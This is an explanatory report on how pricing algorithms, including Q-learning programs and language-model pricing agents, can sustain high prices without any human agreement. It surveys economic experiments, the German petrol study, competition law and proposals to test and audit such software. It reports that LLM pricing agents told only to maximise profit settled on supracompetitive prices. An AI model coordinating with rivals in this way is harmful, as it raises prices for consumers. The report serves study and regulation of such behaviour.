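# Testing and Auditing Pricing Algorithms for Collusion

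## How pricing algorithms can collude, and why the law does not reach them

A pricing algorithm is software that sets a firm's prices from data such as its costs, sales and competitors' prices. Airlines have used such software for decades, and petrol stations, hotels, landlords and online shops now use it too. Some programs follow fixed rules that a programmer wrote. Others learn by trial and error which prices earn the most, and a few firms have begun to set prices with large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

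Two such programs, each working for its own firm, may settle on high prices and keep them there even though nobody at either firm agreed to anything. Competition law mostly forbids agreements between competitors and does not generally forbid high prices. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have therefore proposed focusing on the algorithm itself by banning certain pricing rules, testing programs in simulated markets, auditing the programs firms use, and, with language models, reading the reasoning they write out before choosing a price. Most of this is still proposal or laboratory work.

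### A market with two sellers

Much of the laboratory work takes place in one small simulated market, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, made the usual choice. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each round both set a price at the same moment, and each buyer then takes one of the products or neither. The share of buyers who choose firm *i* is

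$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and the firm's profit for the round is $\pi_i = (p_i - c)\,q_i$. Economists call this form of demand logit. Here *a* is the quality of the product, *c* the cost of making one unit, and $a_0$ the appeal of buying nothing, known as the outside option. The parameter μ measures how different the two products seem to buyers; when it is small, a small gap in price sends nearly everyone to the cheaper seller. The standard values are *a* = 2, *c* = 1, μ = 0.25 and $a_0$ = 0. All sales and profits below are per unit of market size, so that sales of 0.5 mean half of all potential buyers.

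A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. Taking its rival's price as given, its profit is highest where the two effects balance, which with logit demand means $p - c = \mu/(1-q)$. Both firms satisfy this condition when each charges about 1.47. This is the competitive price (technically, the one-shot Nash equilibrium), at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing its price alone. A single owner of both products would not lose a buyer who switched from one to the other, so it would solve $p - c = \mu/(1-2q)$ instead and charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives the two benchmarks as 1.473 and 1.925. The formulas yield the following outcomes for two firms, A and B.

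| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Sales of A | Sales of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.622 | 0.217 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

The last row shows why high prices are hard to sustain. If B charges 1.92, A earns the most in a single round by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit by more than a fifth at B's expense. B has the same incentive to undercut A. If they set prices only once, neither could count on the other to stay at 1.92.

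Firms that meet again and again face a different calculation. Suppose B follows a simple rule: charge 1.92 as long as A does, and after any cut charge 1.47 for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of profit earned a round later. If A leaves its price alone, its stream of profits is worth $0.3375/(1-\delta)$. If A cuts, it collects 0.4117 once and the competitive profit ever after, worth $0.4117 + 0.2230\,\delta/(1-\delta)$ in total. Leaving the price alone is at least as good when

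$$\delta \ge \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2230} \approx 0.39$$

At δ = 0.95, the value Calvano and colleagues used, A's profits are worth 6.75 if it never cuts its price and 4.65 if it does. Software that reprices daily or hourly has a discount factor very near 1, which easily exceeds the threshold. Fast repricing also discourages price cuts because a rival that reacts within the hour leaves the firm that cut its price almost no time to benefit from the extra sales.

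B's rule is a reward-punishment scheme, because it responds to high prices with high prices and to cuts with low ones, which makes cutting unprofitable. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of such a scheme. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) points out that prices above the competitive level (supracompetitive prices) can have other causes, such as a price floor that firms have lobbied a government to impose. Other researchers define algorithmic collusion more widely, as any supracompetitive pricing that algorithms produce without human design. The choice of definition matters to anyone writing a test, because a program can keep prices high for reasons unrelated to punishment.

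To compare experiments, researchers place each outcome between the two benchmarks. The collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly pricing. Some studies compute it from prices instead, and the two versions can differ widely. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the benchmarks, the price version gives 0.50 and the profit version 0.71, because profit changes very little near the monopoly price.

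### What Q-learning programs learned

The arithmetic above shows that high prices can last once firms reach them, but not that a program would ever reach them. Two firms that charge 1.47 in every round are also in equilibrium. As Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) observe in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, repeated-game theory describes the outcomes that firms could sustain but does not predict which one a given learning process will select, so researchers have to run the programs to find out.

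Calvano and colleagues ran Q-learning, a technique from 1989 that was already simple by the standards of 2020. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a cell for every combination of a situation and a price. Each cell holds a running estimate of the total discounted profit that follows from charging that price in that situation. In this experiment the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, and with 15 permitted prices that came to 225 situations and 3,375 cells. After each round the program revises the single cell it has just used:

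$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\,\text{profit} + \delta \times \text{best cell in the next situation}\,]$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the program gives its latest experience. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random to learn about it, and it does this less often over time. The programmers gave it no model of the market and no instructions about the rival.

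Two such programs, one for each firm, consistently ended up charging well above the competitive price. The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each, and the average collusion index was always between 0.70 and 0.90. In the case they studied most closely, it was 0.85, which corresponds roughly to the profit two firms would earn if both charged 1.77. The index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Human subjects in comparable experiments seldom keep prices high once there are three sellers, though some later studies have found groups that do.

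The high prices could still have been a sign of bad learning. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory and therefore could not punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until their programs had finished learning, forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, and then gave control back to its program. The other firm cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually returned to their earlier level over the following five to seven rounds. Where both firms had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whatever the size of the original cut. In more than 95% of cases the forced cut reduced the first firm's discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4%.

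The programs never used the permanent punishment of the textbook example. Calvano and colleagues think this is because the programs often cut prices at random while learning, so a rule that punished every cut forever would have trapped both firms at low prices. They also tested cases where punishment could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices earned little more than the competitive profit, and when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just under the threshold, the index dropped to 0.16. Even that figure overstates the remaining collusion, since the permitted prices do not include exactly 1.47 and two firms charging the nearest price above it would already score about 0.12. Together with the results of the forced cuts, these tests are good evidence that the high prices in this experiment depended on retaliation.

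It is much less clear how far the result carries over to real markets. At the middle of the range of settings, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, or about eight years at one round every five minutes, although prices began to rise well before the end. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but what the programs learned was specific to their partner. When the researchers matched trained programs with new rivals, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Bichler and colleagues note that later studies found the Q-learning results sensitive to the amount of experimentation, the market's structure and whether both firms ran the same algorithm. They also ran a tournament of seven other learning algorithms in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller takes every buyer. Most pairings ended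 near the competitive price, including 20 of the 21 that left out an algorithm called UCB. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

With language models, the objection about time no longer holds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model pricing agents into the same logit market and told each to maximise long-run profit. The instructions said nothing about colluding, but prices became supracompetitive within 300 rounds. Their 2026 revision reports the same result with GPT-5.2. Bichler and colleagues found that such agents reach either high or competitive prices depending on how a firm sets them up, for instance whether an agent reads the raw price history or a summary of its own profits.

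### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce, partly because firms seldom disclose what software they use. The best-known study concerns German petrol stations, where learning software became widely available in 2017 and a transparency law makes every station's prices public. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in four measures of each station's pricing, including how often it changed its price and how quickly it reacted to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

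Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station that is already doing well might be the first to buy new software. The researchers therefore looked at how widely each station's brand had adopted the software. If much of a brand's network had adopted, they reasoned, headquarters was probably subsidising the software, and the decision depended less on a station's own prospects. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarise the results for a legal readership in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), an article with the same main title as the original paper. Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all of them had adopted than where none had. Older accounts quote figures from a working-paper version by Assad, which reported 9% overall and 28% for pairs of stations that had both adopted.

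The pattern of margin increases is stronger evidence of collusion than their size. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adopting the software, and in markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. If the software had only improved demand forecasts, it should have helped stations without competitors too. Clark and Ershov also find that where every station adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, while their response to price rises did not change. This resembles punishment for undercutting, though they concede that it also resembles ordinary price matching.

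The study could not determine whether rival stations were running the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that one supplier, a2i Systems, had sold its software widely in Germany. If two neighbouring stations both bought from a2i, the higher margins may come from the supplier's design rather than from separate programs learning to punish each other. The study also inferred adoption from price data, and it reports no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company involved. The findings fit algorithmic collusion well but do not prove it.

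### The requirement of an agreement

If two petrol stations did what the Q-learning programs did, a competition authority would still struggle to find an offence. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and US courts interpret these terms as requiring an agreement among competitors to limit competition. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. Harrington collects judges' explanations of what an agreement is, all of which describe people's states of mind. American courts speak of "a meeting of minds" or "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", and European courts of "joint intention" or a "concurrence of wills".

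Even a shared understanding does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act if the firms reached it separately. When two firms each raise prices hoping the other will follow, without communicating about it, lawyers call this tacit collusion or conscious parallelism, and US courts treat it as lawful. Judge Richard Posner wrote that sellers have no duty to compete under Section 1, which "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete." Plaintiffs who win have almost always produced evidence of overt communication.

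Judges have practical reasons for this. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Collusion is also hard to prove from prices alone. Harrington describes two firms that regularly follow each other's price increases. The first may be raising its price as an invitation that the second accepts, or both may face the same rise in wholesale cost and one responds faster. The price record looks the same in both cases, and a court cannot observe the reasons behind each decision, so a letter or a recorded meeting is much safer evidence.

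In Harrington's central example, software sets prices instead of managers. The manager of one firm installs a learning program because its developer promises higher profits, and the manager of a competing firm independently does the same. Neither manager knows of the other's decision or understands the program well enough to predict its prices. After some months, prices and profits rise at both firms, and both managers keep the software. The firms have not communicated, and no person knows the strategy that keeps prices up. Harrington concludes that this is lawful under Section 1.

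In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Brambilla (2025) thinks it is uncertain whether the EU's Article 101 covers such a case, and argues that courts should read "concerted practice" broadly enough to include it. When she wrote, no EU or national authority had penalised independent algorithms for colluding. EU competition law also includes Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position and does not require an agreement. Several firms can hold a dominant position together.

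Existing cases about pricing software concern firms with a human agreement or a common supplier. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority acted against two poster sellers on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other and used software to carry out the agreement. In the United States, guests of Atlantic City casino hotels have sued over a program called Rainmaker. They allege that the hotels fed it confidential data and followed its recommended prices about nine times in ten. A federal appeals court held on 29 July 2026 that their claims were plausible, according to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department considers long-standing Sherman Act principles fully applicable to conduct carried out through new technology, and that it has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its case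 against RealPage, a supplier of software for setting rents. In these last two cases, plaintiffs can point to a common supplier and the data passing through it, but they would have no such evidence against two firms that each train their own program on public prices.

In an article in *Science*, Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues (2020) set out the difference in a table that divides collusion into three stages. People first communicate, then adopt pricing rules that include retaliation against anyone who cheats, and finally charge higher prices.

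| Who sets prices | Talks between the firms | Rules that punish a price cut | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Take place, and investigators can find evidence of them | Exist only in managers' minds, out of an investigator's reach | Anyone can see them, but they are hard to judge |
| Software | Do not take place | Sit inside the program, where an investigator can uncover them | Anyone can see them, but they are hard to judge |

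The last column is the same for both. An authority can see what firms charge, but to call a price too high it must know what the competitive price would have been. That is difficult in a real market because, unlike in the logit example, costs and demand are hard to measure. Competition law has concentrated on the first column, which may be empty for algorithms.

The middle column shows why testing might work. A successful cartel rarely has to carry out its threat, so the price war that would expose its rule may never happen, and a manager's intentions leave no data. A program's rule is also hidden, in its code or its table of values, but an investigator who has the program can feed it a price cut that never happened and record the response. Calvano and colleagues did this with their forced cuts. The *Science* article therefore proposes that antitrust policy for algorithms should focus on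 the pricing rules themselves rather than on communications, and make certain rules unlawful. It admits that nobody yet had a workable test for a collusive rule, that learned rules are hard to interpret, and that judges might not want to decide cases on such technical evidence.

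## A rule against algorithms that reward and punish rivals

The *Science* article builds on Harrington's earlier solo argument for banning certain pricing algorithms outright. The ban remains a proposal, but much of the later work on testing and auditing either develops it or objects to it.

Harrington defines collusion as a reward-punishment scheme and treats high prices as its result. He compares the scheme to a contract that enforces itself. No court will punish a firm for breaking a cartel's terms, so the threat has to come from its rivals. The threat works only if the firm would lose more in a price war than it gained by cutting its price, and if its rivals would find the war worth fighting. On this account, the scheme itself harms consumers, but courts punish the conversations that lead to it because a manager's strategy exists only in the manager's head.

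Software largely removes that obstacle because an investigator can inspect or test its pricing rule. Harrington argues that courts would no longer need to use communication as a stand-in for strategy, and that the law could prohibit the strategy itself. He proposes a per se rule, which forbids a practice outright, so a firm could not defend a prohibited algorithm by pointing to its benefits.

Harrington illustrates the idea with a market in which two firms can each charge only a low, competitive price or a high one. A program would break the law if its price depended on the rival's past prices, but a firm could still charge the high price as often as it liked. Harrington does not recommend such a broad ban for real markets, where it would affect many ordinary businesses. Brambilla notes that 53% of the retailers who responded to a 2017 European Commission inquiry tracked competitors' online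 prices, and 67% of those used software to do it.

### Catching colluders and sparing competitors

A workable prohibition has to pick out properties that collusive algorithms have and competitive ones lack. Harrington measures how well it does this with a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{prohibited} \mid \text{competitive})}$$

Suppose a rule catches 80 of every 100 collusive algorithms and wrongly catches 8 of every 100 competitive ones, so the ratio of the two rates is 10. A broader rule would catch more of both kinds. The goal is not simply the highest ratio, because a rule that caught one in 100 collusive algorithms and no competitive ones would have an infinite ratio but almost no effect.

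The ratio also does not account for how common collusion is. If 100 of the 2,000 algorithms in a country are collusive, the rule in this example condemns 80 of them and 152 of the 1,900 competitive ones. About two in three of the condemned firms have then done nothing wrong. Nobody knows the real proportions. Under a per se rule, the innocent firms could dispute the test result but could not argue that their software was good for customers.

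Harrington expects that a high ratio is achievable because the benefits of pricing software do not depend on retaliation. Firms use it to estimate demand, find the most profitable price given that estimate, react quickly when costs or stock levels change, and charge different customers different prices. They can do all of this without influencing a rival's next price. Some of these uses also hinder collusion. Price experiments that improve a demand estimate disrupt a stable high price, and prices that vary from one customer to another are very hard for a rival to monitor.

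The claim is weakest for speed. Software that responds to a change in cost within minutes can respond to a rival's price cut just as fast, and Calvano and colleagues point out in *Science* that quick punishment reduces the temptation to cut prices. Harrington presents the claim as a first impression that needs rigorous study. He accepts that if the useful properties also turn out to be the collusive ones, a prohibition will either catch nobody or discourage competition.

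### Punishment and ordinary competition

Judge Breyer objected that a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' reactions. Harrington answers that Breyer saw no remedy because courts could not observe strategies. With software, a court could order a firm to stop using rules with a specified property. A program would count as non-collusive if its price did not depend on rivals responding in a particular way, for instance by matching an increase or starting a price war after a cut.

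That order would be difficult to carry out on a Q-learning program, which has no separate, removable component for predicting rivals' reactions. Every profit estimate in its table already reflects the effects of those reactions. A crude solution would be to make the program count only the current round's profit. Calvano and colleagues came close to this when they lowered the discount factor, and most of the collusion disappeared. But firms have legitimate reasons to look ahead, such as holding back stock for a busy weekend or winning customers who will return.

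Competitive firms also react to each other's prices. In the logit market described earlier, a firm that considers only the current round earns most by charging 1.66 when its rival charges 1.92, and 1.47 when its rival charges 1.47. It therefore lowers its price when its rival does, even though it isn't trying to punish the rival.

At first, the retaliation in the Q-learning experiment looks almost the same as a reply chosen to maximize profit for a single round. Both programs had been charging 1.78, and after one firm's forced cut the other dropped to about 1.54. If the cut was to 1.60, the most profitable single-round reply would have been about 1.53. But the programs charged 1.78 before the cut and returned to high prices afterwards, whereas a firm that ignored the future would charge about 1.61 against a rival at 1.78. A legal definition of punishment therefore has to cover the whole episode,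 including the return to high prices, because the drop alone is very weak evidence of punishment.

Price matching is harder to classify. If each firm charges whatever its rival charged in the previous round, two firms that start at a high price will stay there, and a patient firm gains nothing by cutting. Yet many shops promise to match competitors' prices, and a court is unlikely to treat every such promise as an offence. The *Science* article lists price matching among the properties to look for because human cartels have used it, though in 2020 nobody knew whether algorithms could learn it. The article also suggests looking for asymmetry, since colluding firms usually respond more strongly to a rival's price cut than to an increase, while competing firms should not. German petrol stations showed this asymmetry after adopting pricing software, but Clark and Ershov could not rule out ordinary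 price matching.

### High prices from poor exploration

A court that could recognise retaliation perfectly would still miss high prices that arise without it. One cause is poor exploration, where a program tries too few alternatives to discover that undercutting would be more profitable, and so stays at a high price by mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reports that in work by Abada and Lambin (2020), learning programs with limited ability to explore reached supracompetitive prices, although they stored too little about the past to encode a threat.

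Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, review further doubts about the Q-learning results. Abada and colleagues found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough. Den Boer and colleagues examined the method's inner workings in 2022 and saw no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily. Neither finding explains why the forced price cuts in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues nearly always cost the firm money. But the findings do mean that a high price in a simulation is not evidence of retaliation unless someone has tested for it.

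*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) gives an example of high prices without punishment. Each seller's program estimates demand from that seller's own prices and sales and ignores rivals' prices, so it cannot recognise a rival's price cut and punish it. A cut affects the program's prices only indirectly, when lost sales change its estimate of demand. In one simulated market, the competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08. Three runs with the same programs and settings ended at different prices, one near the competitive price, one near the joint-profit price and one in between. The programs experimented less over time, as is standard for a seller without competitors. When experimentation did not fade, prices converged to the competitive level, although the experiments reduced the sellers' revenue.

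Sellers in the same study who included rivals' prices in their demand estimates learned the true demand and earned more than sellers who ignored their rivals. When all sellers included rivals' prices, the market also reached the competitive price. A legal rule that discouraged firms from using competitors' public prices could therefore make competition worse.

Economists who follow Harrington's definition treat high prices without threats as a failure to optimise. A firm that overlooks a profitable price cut is giving up profit, so it has good reason to buy better software. If that is right, such prices should not last among competent sellers.

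### An equilibrium without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices can last. In their model, one seller, A, adopts a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns at least as much on average as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The other seller, B, then picks its own pricing method, knowing A's algorithm is in place. If B's method earns it at least as much as random pricing would, both sellers end up with a substantial share of the monopoly profit.

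A simple case shows how this works. Neither seller has any costs, and in each round one buyer, who will pay up to 1, goes to the cheaper seller. Competition would push the price to almost nothing, and a monopolist would charge 1. Let B draw its price at random in every round from one unchanging distribution, in which the chance of a price above *p* is *c*/*p* for any *p* from *c* up to 1. If A charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability *c*/*p* and earns *p* × *c*/*p* = *c* on average, whatever *p* it chooses in that range. With a slight adjustment to the distribution, a price just below 1 becomes A's best choice, and A's algorithm learns to charge it. B now undercuts A in most rounds and earns

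$$\int_c^1 p \cdot \frac{c}{p^2}\,dp = c \ln\frac{1}{c}$$

which is largest when *c* = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37 per round and the buyer pays 0.74 on average, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantee smaller shares in their theorems, but their numerical evidence puts the share at 2/e or more, which is the same 0.74.

B's prices do not respond to A's, so B cannot threaten A. A's algorithm does not punish B either, since it only moves towards prices that would have earned A more. The paper also proves that if A's algorithm meets a stricter condition, having no calibrated regret, B can choose a fixed distribution of prices that puts the two sellers in equilibrium, so neither could earn more by switching to another algorithm. This result contradicts the view that high prices require threats or mistakes.

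A defender of Harrington's definition could reply that a threat still exists but acts slowly. If B tried to take every sale by charging just under A's price, A's algorithm would learn to undercut B, and B's mixture of prices is worthwhile only because of that response. But every program that learns from its profits reacts this way, so a rule broad enough to prohibit it would ban all learned pricing.

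The result is limited to a model with two sellers and fixed total demand, and it depends on the sellers using different kinds of method. The same paper proves that prices in the simple market fall to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret algorithms of the mean-based type, or if both have no calibrated regret. It is unclear how often real firms are in the positions of A and B, although it seems plausible that one seller would adopt standard software and a later entrant would adapt to it.

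### Targeting the price instead

Abada and colleagues, whom Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner quote with approval, argue that consumers suffer from high prices, not from the rule or learning process that produces them. On this view, the law should treat the same way a Q-learning program that retaliates, a program that explored too little, and the pairing of A and B.

A price standard makes it difficult to give firms fair notice. In Wu and Zeevi's market, two pairs of firms could install identical programs, and only the pair whose prices happened to drift upwards would violate the standard. Managers could not tell in advance whether they were about to break the law, and Harrington stresses that a prohibition cannot deter people who cannot recognise a violation. A court would also need to know the competitive price. The law does include other price standards, such as bans on price gouging in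 some US states and on excessive prices in some other countries. Calibrated regret offers a middle option between a price standard and a rule against rewarding and punishing rivals. It compares what a seller earned with what other prices would have earned, and does not require a search for threats.

Harrington's rule is easier to state in advance, but it would miss some harmful prices. No one knows how many it would miss in practice. Retaliation is well documented in one family of simulations and poor exploration in others, but no study has established what share of supracompetitive prices in real markets comes from either.

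### Legal routes to a prohibition

Harrington considers Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act the most promising basis in existing US law. The section prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without proving an agreement. In cartel cases, the FTC has mostly used it against firms that invited a competitor to collude when there was no evidence that the competitor accepted. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, suggest using the same section, or the EU's Article 102, when people design predictable programs and expect competitors to do the same, since evidence of the designers' intent could support a case. They call liability "unclear" when machines learn to collude by themselves.

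A per se rule is in some tension with how the FTC described its powers in 2015, when it said it would apply Section 5 using a framework similar to the rule of reason, which weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits. The commission withdrew that statement in 2021. Harrington would accept a rule-of-reason version for algorithms whose properties have some legitimate use, and would base the choice between the two rules on experimental results.

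The *Science* article also cites *United States v. Coscia*, a 2017 decision, as a precedent for making a programmed rule illegal. Michael Coscia was a futures trader whose program placed large orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could trade on them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because Congress had already banned this practice by statute and there was a human intention for prosecutors to prove. They would have no such statute and no human intention to prove if a firm's program learned to retaliate by itself.

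The same article also suggests making firms legally responsible for whatever pricing rules their algorithms learn, which would give them a reason to monitor their software. Companies are already liable for antitrust violations by their employees, even when the employees disobey instructions. Harrington doubts that courts would extend this liability to software under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because an agreement requires mutual understanding. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language. Similarly, two programs might coordinate prices without any mutual understanding.

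In 2017 lawyers at the firm Hausfeld took the opposite view, arguing that ignorance is no defence because programmers can always build in compliance with the Sherman Act. Harrington questions what compliance would mean, since people may lawfully coordinate through their prices alone and an owner would therefore not be liable for a program that does the same. The Justice Department took a similar position in 2017, writing that competitors who independently adopt similar algorithms are unlikely to be liable. Holding owners responsible for their algorithms would therefore add little unless legislators or courts also recognised a new offence.

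Article 101 of the EU treaty leaves a similar gap. European courts have dealt with software that passes a restriction from one firm to another. In the *Eturas* case, an online booking platform capped the discounts that travel agencies could offer, and the EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume the agencies knew of the cap. Brambilla contrasts this with algorithms that reach high prices separately. In those cases, it is uncertain whether there is a concerted practice, whether it would count as a restriction "by object" (one that needs no proof of its effects), and whether the developer or the user should be liable. She proposes making both liable under rules such as strict product liability, and adding design constraints, compulsory audits and compliance certificates. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has much the same structure as Article 101 and leaves the same uncertainty.

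### Restrictions in late 2026

US states have been more active than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Assembly Bill 325 on 6 October 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute. As Arnold & Porter (2025) report, nobody may now use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" in a conspiracy to restrain trade. The law also forbids coercing another business into adopting a recommended price, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026).

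California's amendment covers only "common" pricing algorithms. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is common only if it has two or more users and draws on competitor data. Two firms that each train their own program therefore fall outside the law, even if the programs punish every price cut. The amendment does make lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. However, A&O Shearman's *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion* notes that some lawyers see the conspiracy provision as mostly restating existing law and the ban on coercion as the real change.

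New York's Assembly Bill A1417B, enacted in October 2025, applies only to residential landlords, according to Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted in New York and California* (2025). It targets software that combines data from several landlords and recommends rents. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage follows the same pattern. In a proposed settlement of November 2025, the company agreed to stop using competitors' current confidential data to recommend rents, and to train its models on competitors' confidential data only if it is at least a year old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases. That term comes closer than the others to regulating a pricing rule, but it applies to one supplier's shared product and does not cover retaliation.

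A separate group of laws covers the use of shoppers' personal data to set individual prices. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently restricted the practice, according to Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). New York requires businesses to disclose it, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* reported that New York legislators were considering replacing the disclosure requirement with a broader ban, and that other states, including Illinois and Pennsylvania, were weighing measures.

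Most court cases have centered on shared data. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas casino hotels in August 2025, and the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against Atlantic City hotels in July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss if it alleges that competitors gave a software company confidential information, which the company pooled to recommend prices. Under that consensus, a claim fails if plaintiffs cannot allege such pooling. Davis Polk adds that courts still disagree about whether the per se rule or the rule of reason applies.

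None of these statutes, settlements or decisions adopts a reward-punishment standard. The next table compares how the proposed standards and California's law would treat four situations.

| Situation | Ban on reward-punishment schemes | Ban on supracompetitive prices | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms' separate programs learn to retaliate | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not covered |
| Two firms' separate programs explore too little and stay at high prices | Allowed | Prohibited | Not covered |
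| A competitive firm lowers its price after a rival does | Allowed, if the test can tell it from punishment | Allowed | Not covered if the software is the firm's own |
| Competitors agree to follow one supplier's prices, which draw on their data | Depends on the supplier's pricing rule | Prohibited if prices rise | Prohibited |

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, consider the current approach counterproductive. They criticize the California and New York laws, and a bill that was before Congress when they wrote in July 2026, because they read them all as attempts to suppress implicit communication between algorithms. They study programs that see only their own profits and learn well enough to leave no calibrated regret. They prove that, for a broad class of these programs, there are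 some games in which play keeps forming patterns, and a player who follows the pattern earns more than any single fixed action would bring. The programs thus create valuable information for each other without being given a channel for it, and a law against all such information would also forbid learning that leads to competitive outcomes.

The proof relies on specially constructed games, and prices may be more competitive in standard markets. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner prove that mean-based algorithms settle at or next to the competitive price in several common market models. California's statute is also narrower than the criticism suggests, since it covers software that several businesses use, not implicit signals between separate programs. The objection would be stronger against a future law that required competing algorithms to be independent.

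## Testing an algorithm in a simulated market

A ban on reward-punishment schemes is useful only if someone can tell whether a program contains one. Harrington suggests two ways to check. In static testing, an inspector reads the program's code or stored values without running it. In dynamic testing, the inspector runs the program on chosen inputs and records the prices it sets. Both methods are still proposals for pricing programs. Researchers test programs they have built themselves, but no competition authority appears to require a test before a firm starts using its software.

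### Reading a program without running it

A Q-learning program is the easiest kind to read. An inspector can write out its complete pricing rule by noting the price with the highest estimate in each of the 225 situations in its table. Harrington warns that this becomes harder as the number of prices and situations grows. If four firms could each choose among 100 prices, a program that remembered only the previous round would face 100 million situations.

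Even a small table can be hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the standard logit market and examined their tables. For comparison, they wrote two rules that punish price cuts and stored them in tables of the same size. The hand-written tables show clear bands, with high prices where the rival has kept its price up and low prices where it has not. The learned tables look like noise except around the prices each pair had settled on. Because the programs experimented less as training went on, they rarely encountered other situations, and many cells still held their starting values or estimates based on a few visits. An inspector looking for bands would probably have cleared most of these programs, even though they charged well above the competitive price on average.

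Neural networks are even harder to interpret, because their prices depend on the combined effect of many stored weights, and no single weight corresponds to a rule about rivals. Harrington concludes that static testing is unlikely to work in practice for such programs. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) add in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that expert review of source code is expensive and could expose a developer's trade secrets.

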